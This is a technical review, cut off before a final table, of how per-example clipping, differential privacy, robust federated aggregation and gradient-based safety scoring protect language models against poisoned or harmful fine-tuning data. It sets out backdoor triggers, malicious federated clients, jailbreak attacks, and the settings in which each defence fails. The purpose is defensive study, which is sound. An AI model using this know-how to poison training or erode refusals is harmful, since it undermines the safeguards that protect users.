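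Clipping may barely protect some parameters. If only the contaminated examples affect a parameter, clipping their gradients tenfold shrinks both the numerator and the denominator of AdamW's update, so the parameter moves about as far as it would have without clipping. Plain gradient descent would keep the bound, but it is harder to use with language models. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) mentions difficulties using it to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B.

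LoRA's small matrices come in pairs, A and B, whose product changes one of the frozen weight matrices. Khadangi and colleagues clip each pair jointly, using the length

√(‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²)

and give each pair its own threshold. These limits add up. With 64 pairs and a threshold of 1 for each, one example's full gradient can still have a length of √64 = 8. A single threshold across all the pairs gives a tighter limit and preserves the direction of the whole gradient, which separate thresholds can change.

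B usually starts at zero, which makes the gradient of A zero on the first step. Gradient lengths measured before training therefore reflect only B, so it is better to measure them again after a few steps. The clipping limit also applies to the gradients of A and B, not to those of the weights that their product changes, and an example with a long gradient in one set of parameters may not have a long one in the other.

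### Memory and time

Keeping a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of memory. With 7 billion trainable parameters at two bytes each, one gradient takes 14 GB, and the gradients for a batch of 20 examples take 280 GB. With LoRA and 20 million trainable parameters, the same batch takes 0.8 GB.

Clipping needs only the length of each gradient, and code can find that without storing the gradient itself. In a linear layer, let aₜ be the input at token t and bₜ the gradient of the loss with respect to the output there. One example's gradient for the layer is Σₜ bₜaₜᵀ, and its squared length is

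Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(bₛ · bₜ)

The code computes these dot products between tokens, uses them to calculate the factor by which to shrink each example's gradient, and then runs a second backward pass with each example's loss multiplied by its factor.

This saves memory, but comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation for long texts. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues report that fast methods need extra memory on the order of B × min(T², d²), where B is the batch size, T the number of tokens and d the width of the layer. Their method instead estimates the gradients' lengths using random numbers. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on long documents, this method performed as well as exact clipping and used much less memory and computation.

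Training AlexNet with per-example clipping took about 1.3 times as long as with whole-batch clipping, but the gain in accuracy justified the extra time. Nobile and Grohs found that the extra time outweighed the benefit on GPT-2, a small language model.

They suggest an approximation for people who use gradient accumulation, which splits a large batch into mini-batches and adds up their gradients before taking a step. Clipping each mini-batch's gradient, rather than each example's, adds almost no overhead. With 64 mini-batches of eight sequences, an outlier can drown out only the other seven sequences in its own mini-batch. Clipping this way slightly lowered GPT-2's validation loss at all three learning rates they tried, for example from 3.350 to 3.341. When memory limits each mini-batch to one example, the method is exact per-example clipping.

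### Early tests on poisoned data

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested clipping against harmful training data on small classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They first measured how the gradients of poisoned examples differ from those of clean ones. In one experiment, they laid images of coats over images of dresses, labelled the results as dresses, and added 100 of them to the training data. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and had a negative cosine with them, so they pulled the model the other way. The difference in length was greater when they retrained a classifier that had already learnt the clean data, because the clean gradients had become small.

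Another experiment used a backdoor, in which the model was meant to learn to associate a small white square in the corner of an image with the label "coat". The gradients from the backdoored images stood out at first, but the differences faded as the model learnt the new feature, which did not conflict much with the features it had already learnt. This is probably the better analogy for harmful fine-tuning, because a model can learn to answer harmful requests without getting worse at the user's task.

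Clipping without added noise had mixed results. In the first two rows of the table, there were 40% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and the figures show the accuracy lost as a share of the clean model's accuracy. In the other two rows, the attacker added one poisoned example to make the model misclassify a chosen target, and the figures show the share of targets for which this worked.

| Attack | Threshold | No clipping | Clipping |
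|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 4.0 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Optimised poisons | 2.0 | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| One poison, shopping records | 0.1 | 46.6% | 9.3% |
| One poison, photographs | 0.1 | 50.0% | 21.0% |

Clipping worked well against a single poisoned example, though on the photographs it reduced the model's accuracy by almost half. No clipping threshold helped against the optimised poisons. Nearly all of these poisons were copies of one image, so the attack relied on many examples pushing the model in the same direction.

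The same weakness appeared when the attacker could add several poisons to the shopping records. Tightening the clipping threshold from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still succeeded on at least 94% of targets at every threshold.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. In Hong and colleagues' retraining experiments, the model was already familiar with the clean data, which helped the poisoned examples stand out. A user's fine-tuning data are usually new to the model, so ordinary examples may have large gradients too.

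### What noise adds

Hong and colleagues took clipping from differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. DP-SGD clips each gradient and then adds random noise to the sum:

(1/B) · ( Σᵢ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ + noise )

The noise in each parameter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping limits how much one example can add to the sum, and noise of a similar size hides whether the example was included.

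Together they give a guarantee about the finished model, including the indirect effects that the limit of 3ηC leaves out. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and O any set of possible trained models. Training is differentially private if

P(O given D) ≤ e^κ · P(O given D′) + δ

Here κ is the privacy budget, which most papers write as ε, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller κ means stronger protection.

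Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this from one changed example to k poisoned ones by applying the inequality k times. Their theorem covers any goal an attacker might have. If the goal is to raise the ASR, the result for δ = 0 is

expected ASR with k poisons ≤ e^(kκ) × expected ASR without them

With κ = 0.1, 10 poisoned examples can multiply the expected ASR by at most 2.7, and 20 by at most 7.4. An attacker who wants a tenfold increase needs at least 24. But with κ = 5, a single poisoned example could in theory multiply the expected ASR by 148, so the bound gives no protection if the starting ASR is 1% or more. DP-SGD has a positive δ, which weakens the bound slightly.

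Ma and colleagues designed attacks on private versions of two simple statistical models, and none did as much damage as the theorem allows. But the attacks got stronger as k, the number of poisoned examples, grew. On a dataset of 1,598 wines, poisoning 100 moved the model's rating of a poor wine much closer to a high one.

A more basic problem for ordinary fine-tuning data is that the bound compares the poisoned run with a clean run on the same task. If clean data alone raise the ASR to 60%, the guarantee does not lower it.

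Adding noise can also reduce the model's accuracy. Hong and colleagues added enough noise to cut the attacker's success rate to 7% when several poisons were used at once, but the model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy.

### Tests on language models

Recent privacy studies have separated the effects of clipping and noise in language models. The most useful is Noor, Lyu and Jiang's *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They hid email addresses and phone numbers in about 83,000 fine-tuning examples, repeating each between one and 50 times, and tried to make the model reveal them. They compared ordinary training, per-example clipping with C = 1, and DP-SGD with the same threshold and a privacy budget of 5, using LoRA and AdamW throughout. The table gives the lowest number of repetitions tested at which they could extract at least half of the addresses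 and numbers.

| Model | Ordinary | Clipping only | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

VaultGemma had already been through differentially private pretraining, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation of that training text either.

Clipping helped on two of the four models, which needed more repetitions before they revealed the information. That agrees with Hong and colleagues' result for several poisons. It also shows that clipping can have an effect under AdamW, even though the formal bound no longer holds. DP-SGD stopped extraction completely, even though a privacy budget of 5 gives almost no guarantee for an example repeated 50 times.

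*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* likewise found that gradient clipping without noise reduced memorisation in Llama 3.2 3B. But a memorised phone number, for example, comes from only a few examples, and the model wouldn't learn it from the rest of the data. Ordinary examples can weaken refusals by themselves, so suppressing a few of them may do much less to preserve refusals.

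A clipped model may also look safer because it has learnt less. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes that clipping, together with a change in how batches are sampled, can affect both performance and memorisation even without noise. The researchers therefore trained Gemma 3 1B until its loss on held-out data matched that of ordinary training. Tests of refusals should also compare clipped and ordinarily trained models at matched held-out loss.

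Less evidence exists on how much clipping alone reduces task performance. In *Is Privacy Noise Helpful Regularization or Harmful Optimization Noise*, a student report from 2026, Tao reports a loss of only 0.4 to 0.7 points of accuracy on a text classification task for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. But Tao also writes that the experiments should be "repeated with measured results", so these figures may not be measurements. The SwiftKey experiment is better evidence that clipping without noise can have almost no effect on performance above some threshold but harm it below, though that model was built for a phone keyboard.

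### Simpler ways to limit movement

Per-example clipping needs to be compared with methods that reduce how much fine-tuning changes the model as a whole. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss from ordinary data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of accumulation steps, training for more epochs where learning was slower. The best combination cut the ASR from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, tuning these settings cut the ASR from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

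They also tried an exponential moving average (EMA) of the parameters, which blends each new version of the model with an average of earlier ones:

average_new = ρ · average_old + (1 − ρ) · θ

The table compares these methods, LoRA and gradient clipping on Dolly. AdvBench is a set of plainly harmful requests. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards, along with harmless prompts that test whether the model is still helpful.

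| Method | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | Score, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
| Gradient clipping | 9.6% | 50.0% | 73.3 |
| Tuned settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |
| LoRA | 3.7% | 44.4% | 73.3 |
| EMA | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0 |

This is the closest published result to a test of clipping on refusals, and clipping was the weakest of the four remedies. Kim and colleagues do not give the threshold or say what they clipped, but they cite work on ordinary whole-batch clipping, so their result is probably weak evidence about per-example clipping.

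With the best setting, ρ = 0.25, EMA cut the ASR from 16.0% to 2.5%, an impressive result that is hard to explain from the formula. After ten steps, the original model's weight in the average would be 0.25¹⁰, or less than one in a million. If training instead continued from the average at each step, each step would only be a quarter shorter. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the drop, so anyone adopting the method should check how the code applies the average.

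Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, note that averaging parameters steadies fine-tuning but makes the model lag behind ordinary training, because the average includes old parameters. They propose a correction that removes the lag. The lag may help preserve safety by keeping the model closer to its starting point, so the corrected version would need its own safety test.

The dataset and the model matter as well as the training settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Orca, another public instruction dataset, the ASR was 0%, compared with 16.0% for a similar amount of Dolly. Some other models also remained more damaged after tuning. Qwen2.5-3B's ASR on AdvBench fell from 63.5% to 13.3%, and it still complied with about two-thirds of the WildJailbreak requests.

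A lower learning rate can help even when unusual examples cause the harm. Guan and colleagues found that the outliers they selected did more harm at higher learning rates, though the harm levelled off above about 5 × 10⁻⁵. They suggested a lower rate as a simple remedy.

For most projects, the learning rate and batch size are the first things to tune, since changing them requires no new code and direct evidence supports it. If the diagnostic runs still suggest that the examples with the largest gradients are causing the loss of safety, the next step is per-example clipping, which should be practical with LoRA.

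## Combining updates with medians and trimmed means

Clipping shortens long gradients but still averages them, whereas robust aggregation replaces the average. Most robust aggregation rules come from federated learning, as do the published tests of whether they protect refusals. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. The median and trimmed mean gave little or no protection in those tests. Rules that compare whole updates sometimes worked, most clearly when the honest clients had similar data.

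### One server and many clients

In each round of federated training, the server sends the current model to some or all of the clients, and each client trains it for a few steps on its own data. The clients then send back their updates, the changes they made to the parameters, and the server adds the average update to its model. With LoRA, the updates cover only the small added matrices.

Averaging lets one client decide the result. If four honest updates add up to s, a fifth client can make the average any v it chooses by sending 5v − s. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one client that can send anything, which researchers call a Byzantine client. Below, n is the number of updates the server receives and f is the number from malicious clients.

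### Four rules

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the n proposed changes to that parameter and takes the middle one. The median tolerates any f below half of n.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It drops the largest fraction β of the values and the smallest fraction β, then averages the rest, so it tolerates up to a fraction β of malicious updates.

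Both rules are simple and fast, but *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that they become less accurate as the number of parameters d grows. If we know only that the honest updates have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the error of either rule can reach the order of σ√(εd), according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). That is √d times the best possible error, or about 4,500 times for a LoRA update with 20 million parameters.

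Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them.
3. Keep the update with the smallest total and discard the rest.

Krum's original guarantee holds only when n is at least 2f + 3. Keeping a single update discards most of the honest clients' work, so a variant called Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the smallest totals.

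DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, is a spectral filter from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. It looks for a direction in which a group of updates leans together:

1. Pick a random sample of the parameters, which keeps the computation small.
2. Subtract the average update, and find the direction along which the updates vary most.
3. Score each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and discard the highest scores.
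4. Repeat with other samples, then average the updates that survived every pass.

DnC targets the problem that Diakonikolas and Kane regard as central, because bad updates that share a direction add variance along it even if none stands out alone. DnC requires an estimate of f, the number of bad updates, to set how many updates it discards, and fewer than half of the updates can be bad.

Such rules can stop crude sabotage. In *FedSecurity* (2023), one of seven clients training the language model Pythia-1B sent Byzantine updates that sharply raised the test loss. Multi-Krum, which kept two of the seven updates each round, largely removed the effect. A client that trains normally on harmful answers is harder to catch, because its update comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

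### How alike honest updates must be

All four rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule's robustness by the smallest κ for which this always holds:

‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest updates from their mean)

The guarantee therefore weakens as the honest clients' data become more varied. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.75 for three malicious clients out of ten and 2 for four out of ten. With three out of ten, even the output of a rule with the best possible κ can be almost as far from the honest mean as a typical honest client's update is. Krum's κ in that case lies between 1.3 and 10.2.

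The median can also fail when no client is malicious. If three clients propose the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mean moves every parameter by a third, but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change.

### The most direct test

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested these rules against clients that train on harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA for 100 rounds. Seven honest clients trained on data from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two datasets of real chatbot conversations. Three malicious clients trained on harmful requests with harmful answers, taken from the public dataset BeaverTails or written by another language model. Each client had 500 examples. In every round the server sampled three of the ten clients, and each trained for ten steps.

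The table gives results for LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. Both safety rates are percentages of AdvBench requests that the model answered safely, one according to a list of phrases and the other according to a judge model. Helpfulness is the first-turn MT-Bench score, out of 10.

| Method | Safe, phrase list | Safe, judge model | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no malicious clients | 82.9 | 66.2 | 4.19 |
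| Average | 49.8 | 26.0 | 4.14 |
| Median | 48.7 | 23.9 | 3.88 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.0 | 26.4 | 4.20 |
| Krum | 55.4 | 27.9 | 4.16 |
| DnC | 56.0 | 25.4 | 4.00 |
| Average, then training on safety data | 77.3 | 84.2 | 4.23 |

The attack lowered the phrase-list rate by 33 points, and Krum and DnC recovered about six. On the judge model's count, Krum gained two points and DnC gained none. The full results include larger improvements than the 4 points the abstract reports as the best from existing defences. For example, with WildChat and the machine-written attack data, DnC raised the phrase-list rate from 30.6% to 45.6%. The judge model's rate rose only from 5.8% to 9.0%, so most of the extra answers counted as safe on the phrase list were probably not safe.

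Ye and colleagues' explanation is that harmful and ordinary examples change the model in similar ways, since both teach it to answer directly and in detail, without refusing. In another run, with four malicious clients out of ten and three kinds of honest data, they compared the directions of the clients' updates and found that the malicious ones did not form a separate cluster. Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

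If they are right, this is generic drift in another setting. Honest clients' updates already push the model towards compliance, and malicious clients' updates push it further in the same direction, so a rule that relies on disagreement between updates has little to detect.

### Was the test fair?

The starting model was the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, so the 82.9% measures safe behaviour the model learned from the honest clients' conversations during the experiment. The test shows whether aggregation lets a model learn to refuse despite interference, which is related to but different from preserving an aligned model's refusals.

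Sampling three clients at a time is a more serious problem. Of the 120 ways to choose three clients from ten, 21 include exactly two malicious clients and one includes three, so malicious clients formed a majority in 22 possible draws, or 18%. Over 100 rounds, that is about 18 rounds in which no rule that relies on an honest majority could have worked.

Even in the other rounds, the rules had too few updates. Krum's original guarantee needs five updates to handle one malicious client. With three, its first step uses 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, so every update scores zero and the rule can't choose between them. The code must have used some variant or setting that avoids this. Bareilles and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version that counts one more neighbour and needs only n > 2f. Three updates with one malicious client meet this condition, but the bound is loose, with κ as high as 11.7.

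A symmetric trimmed mean of three values is the ordinary mean if it drops nothing and the median if it drops the top and bottom values, so the trimmed mean was hardly tested as a separate rule. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes the same overlap between the trimmed mean and the median with four clients. The trimmed mean's 46.0% should therefore have matched either the mean's 49.8% or the median's 48.7%. That it matched neither suggests that differences of about three points in the table are noise.

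Ye and colleagues also ran the experiment with 50 and 100 clients, 30% of them malicious. With 100 clients, the phrase-list rate was 79.2% without an attack. Under attack, it was 37.3% with averaging, 45.2% with Krum and 46.5% with DnC. The results with 50 clients were similar. These runs would answer the objection if the server had sampled many clients per round, but Ye and colleagues do not report how many it sampled. If it still sampled three, malicious clients would have had a majority in about 21% of rounds, slightly more than before. If it sampled 15 of the 50, they would have had a majority in about 2% of rounds, and the failure of Krum and DnC would be much stronger evidence.

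### A test with every client present

Later the same year, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) ran a better-designed test in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They started from Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, which already had safety training. All 15 clients took part in every round and only three were malicious, so honest clients always had a large majority. Krum's condition would therefore have held, but the researchers did not test Krum. The 12 honest clients trained either all on medical exam questions (MedQA), all on maths problems (MetaMathQA), or six on each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench after 20 rounds. Before fine-tuning, it was 1.3%.

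| Rule | 12 medical clients | 12 maths clients | 6 medical, 6 maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. ClippedClustering shortens long updates, groups them by direction and averages the larger group.

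The medical column shows that aggregation can preserve an aligned model's refusals almost perfectly with no safety data. Accuracy on the medical questions was only slightly lower with DnC (63.6%) than with averaging (64.5%). The harmful updates were distinguishable when all the honest clients were doing the same narrow task, so harmful updates don't always look like ordinary ones.

Every rule failed with mixed tasks, probably because the updates then differ most between medicine and maths, so a spectral filter or a clustering method separates the two subjects instead of separating harmful updates from honest ones. DnC also did much worse than plain averaging on maths alone, which is harder to explain. It may have discarded honest updates, but wrongly removing three honest clients would raise the malicious share only from 20% to 25%, which seems too little to account for a jump from 49.5%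 to 85.5%. A practitioner can't assume that a rule that worked on one task will be harmless on the next.

The median gave no useful protection in any of the three columns, even though 20% contamination is far below its breakdown point. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the three malicious clients propose the three highest values for some parameter. The median of the 15 values is the eighth lowest of the 12 honest ones. If honest values follow a normal distribution, that is about 0.3 standard deviations above their centre. The malicious values shift the mean by a fifth of their distance from that centre, so the median does better only when they lie more than about 1.5 standard deviations out. An update that spreads its harm over millions of parameters need not be that far out in any of them. The median's error stays bounded, but it can still be large enough to undo refusals.

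### Newer models and trained detectors

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design on newer base models, sampling three of ten clients per round. The table gives the safety rate, as scored by the judge model, with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no malicious clients | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| Average | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4% | 43.5% |
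| Multi-Krum | 20.6% | 59.0% |
| DnC | 16.9% | 67.1% |
| Trained probe | 77.1% | 96.9% |

On Llama, the aggregation rules did about as badly as in the 2024 test. On Qwen, DnC recovered 44% of the lost safety and Multi-Krum 29%, even though some rounds had a malicious majority. DnC also lowered the helpfulness score from 5.15 to 4.58. The 2024 result therefore doesn't hold equally for every model, though no rule came close to full protection.

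The probe in the last row is a linear classifier. Tao and colleagues trained it before federated training began, on updates they had labelled harmful or ordinary. Its input is the LoRA changes in the model's first layer, scaled to equal length, and the server gives less weight to clients the probe flags. In the version shown, each client trains a second set of LoRA matrices just for this check. With three malicious clients out of ten, the probe flagged all three and no honest ones. In a round with one honest client and two malicious ones, the server can also use the probe to give nearly all the weight to the honest client, which no majority rule can do.

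So a probe trained on labelled examples could separate harmful updates from ordinary ones in this experiment. Ye and colleagues found no clusters, but the two results are compatible if larger differences between clients hide a small, consistent difference that the harmful clients share. The probe may partly be detecting the BeaverTails dataset, since the harmful updates came from one source and the ordinary ones from another. It also needs every client to start from the same random LoRA values, and a probe trained for one model may not work on another.

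Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, used Llama-3.1-8B and the same sampling, but changed the training topic every 100 rounds, from physical safety to privacy, deception and digital security. After the fourth topic, the average phrase-list rate was 53.8% with plain averaging, 59.3% with FLAME, which filters suspicious updates, and 57.6% with LASA, which filters them layer by layer. The rate was 92.5% with Ma and colleagues' own detector, which they retrain for each topic. One of Tao and colleagues' fixed probes scored 90.0% after the second topic, 56.2% after the third and 90.8% after the fourth, so a trained detector can also fail when the data change.

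Both 2026 studies agree with the 2024 result that general-purpose rules leave most of the damage in place when the server samples three clients. Neither study repeated the test with every client present, so the medical result still comes from one model and one set of runs.

### Splitting one batch into groups

A single trainer has no clients but can imitate them by splitting each batch into k groups of b examples, averaging the gradients within each group, and combining the k averages with a robust rule. If the rule is a median, this is the median-of-means, the estimator that Lecué and Lerasle apply to machine learning. There appears to be no published test of how it affects an aligned model's refusals, so what follows comes from theory and related experiments.

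If a batch of 64 examples is split into eight groups of eight, three bad examples can affect at most three groups. The median of eight values can withstand three bad ones, so the procedure is guaranteed to tolerate 3 bad examples in 64, or about 5%. Groups of four would tolerate seven bad examples, because there would be 16 groups.

The number of clean groups varies from batch to batch. If a share ε of the data is bad and the trainer forms groups at random, a group of b examples contains no bad ones with probability (1 − ε)ᵇ.

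| Bad examples in the data | Clean groups, b = 4 | Clean groups, b = 8 | Clean groups, b = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% |

The rule relies on a majority of the groups being clean. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, found the same dependence in a federated setting where every client was honest but some had a few poisoned examples in their data. The examples taught a backdoor triggered by words such as "Firstly". Krum kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and failed once most of them did. Random grouping similarly spreads bad examples across groups. *FedDetox* (2026) also considers clients who don't know that their data are toxic, and cleans the data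 on each client's device before training.

Small groups bias the median. Suppose a tenth of the examples have a gradient of 1 for some parameter and the rest have 0, so the mean is 0.1. With groups of one, the median is 0, and the model never learns from that tenth. With groups of ten, about 65% of groups contain at least one such example, and the typical median is 0.1, which matches the mean. The bias disappears only when most groups contain one of the rare examples, but then a harmful tenth of the data would also affect the median. The median therefore can't filter out rare poisoned examples without also filtering out a rare skill or a small set of refusals that the developer mixed in.

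*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the general trade-off. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and writing α for the share of bad groups, the error of the median is at most

α/√b + 1/√(bk) + 1/b

The second term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the whole batch grows. The last term is the bias from skewed data, which adding more groups does not reduce. For a batch of 64 in groups of eight, both terms are 1/8. With groups of two, the bias term rises to 1/2. The trimmed mean avoids the bias term but needs stronger assumptions about how rare extreme gradients are.

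Grouping also makes outliers harder to detect. In a group of eight, a gradient of length 100 adds 12.5 to the group's average, which still stands out if the other gradients have a length of about 1, but a less extreme outlier may not. Averaging b gradients divides the outlier's contribution by b but reduces the random variation between groups only by √b, so the outlier stands out √b times less, or 2.8 times less in a group of eight. If its group passes the filter, its whole contribution goes into the update. Krum, by contrast, discards seven-eighths of the data when it chooses one group of eight from a batch of 64, which makes each step about 2.8 times as noisy as averaging the whole batch.

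The trainer must keep all k group averages in memory at once. Eight of them take 320 MB with 20 million LoRA parameters and 112 GB with 7 billion trainable parameters.

Like clipping, grouping does not remove generic drift, because most random groups will share it.

Grouping by source looks more promising than grouping at random. A developer who buys data from ten suppliers can treat each one as a client. If one supplier's data are harmful, they then affect only one group instead of most of them. Li and colleagues' results suggest grouping by supplier separately for each task, because differences between tasks may otherwise hide the harmful supplier. The results also suggest using a rule that compares whole updates, and checking the ASR on each task before relying on it.

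## Scoring examples against a safety reference

Clipping, trimming and robust aggregation target unusual examples, regardless of how those examples affect refusals. A safety reference is data or a score that shows what safe and unsafe behaviour look like. A provider can use it to rank training examples by the harm they are likely to do, or to correct each training step directly. Methods that use a safety reference have much better test results than generic estimators, though mostly on data to which researchers had added harmful examples.

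### The basic score

The gradient-based rankings use the same quantity as the diagnostic for outliers, an example's contribution to the safety lost in one training step. For a safety measure S and an example with gradient gᵢ, the score is

sᵢ = gᵢ · ∇S

The score is the gradient's length times the cosine of its angle with the unsafe direction, scaled by ‖∇S‖, so training on an example with a positive score should make the model less safe.

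Clipping depends only on the length of an example's gradient. Suppose ‖∇S‖ is 1. An odd but harmless example whose gradient has length 10 and is at right angles to the unsafe direction scores 0, yet clipping to length 1 would shrink its gradient tenfold. An ordinary-looking example with length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5, and clipping would leave it unchanged. A refusal with length 5 and a cosine of −0.4 scores −2, so it protects the model, but clipping would remove four-fifths of its effect. Ranking by loss has a similar weakness, because the loss doesn't show whether training on an example makes the model more or less safe.

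### GradShield: two words as a measure of safety

The score needs a safety measure with a gradient, which the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't have. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, use the first token of the model's answer to a harmful request:

S = logit of "I" − logit of "Sure"

Aligned models usually begin a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot". When Hu and colleagues trained three models on data that included harmful examples, "Sure" replaced "I" as the most likely opening within 10 to 15 steps on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 on Llama-2. A single harmful request was enough to compute the score, and the results correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others.

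GradShield proves that an example's score approximates the effect of leaving that example out, which is the model's expected safety without the example minus its expected safety with it. The approximation error grows with the number of training steps and the square of the learning rate. To save time, GradShield scores examples only on the starting model, so it may miss some that become damaging later in training.

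The provider doesn't need to know how much of the data is harmful:

1. Fine-tune on everything and test the model's safety. If it passes, stop.
2. If it fails, score every example using the original aligned model.
3. Fit the scores with one normal distribution and with a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, drop the examples that score above the lower group. Otherwise, drop those more than two standard deviations above the mean.
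4. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining examples, then test safety and utility. Lower the cut-off if safety fails, raise it if utility fails, and reject the job if no cut-off passes.

Scoring takes about as long as one epoch, which Hu and colleagues describe as a 25% overhead on a four-epoch job. That figure leaves out the second fine-tuning run, so if a dataset fails the first test, the whole process will take more than twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

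The table gives the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 examples of one other kind. Llama Guard is a guardrail model that reads the text of each example.

| Method | Harmful answers | Red-team conversations | Identity examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
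| Llama Guard filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Safety examples added | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

GradShield matched ordinary fine-tuning on summary quality. It outperformed the content filters most clearly on the identity examples, which contain nothing openly harmful. Llama Guard did nearly as well as GradShield on the openly harmful answers, so a provider worried only about accidental contamination with such answers may not need gradients.

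The abstract's claim that the ASR stayed below 6% throughout is roughly right for the main experiments, though the ASR reached 6% on the red-team conversations and 7% when every harmful answer began "I can help with this". It was much higher when most of the data were harmful.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | GradShield, first cut-off | GradShield, second cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
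| 30% | 98% | 2% | Not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

Even so, the result at 70% is beyond any generic estimator, since none has a breakdown point above one half.

Every dataset in these experiments contained inserted examples, so they do not test generic drift. If ordinary examples together caused the damage, their scores would probably form a single group. GradShield would then start by dropping only the examples that scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, about 2% of them if the scores were normally distributed, and most of the drift would remain.

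### SafeTulu: filtering ordinary data

*Follow the Gradient* applies a related score to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples that includes little openly harmful text. Full gradients for so many examples would take up far too much space, so its method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses them. It computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and uses random projections to reduce each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix. It then approximates that matrix by the product of two vectors, u and v, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between examples a and b is

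Σ over layers (uₐ · u_b)(vₐ · v_b)

Scoring the whole collection with a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, took 61 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. The safety reference was 43,469 unsafe answers from a public dataset, grouped into clusters. The researchers removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and called the rest SafeTulu.

The table shows how often GCG, a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of text to each harmful request, succeeded against the trained models, averaged over three training runs. The language-model judge removed the 20% of examples whose text it rated least safe. The fourth column gives results for He and colleagues' gradient ranking.

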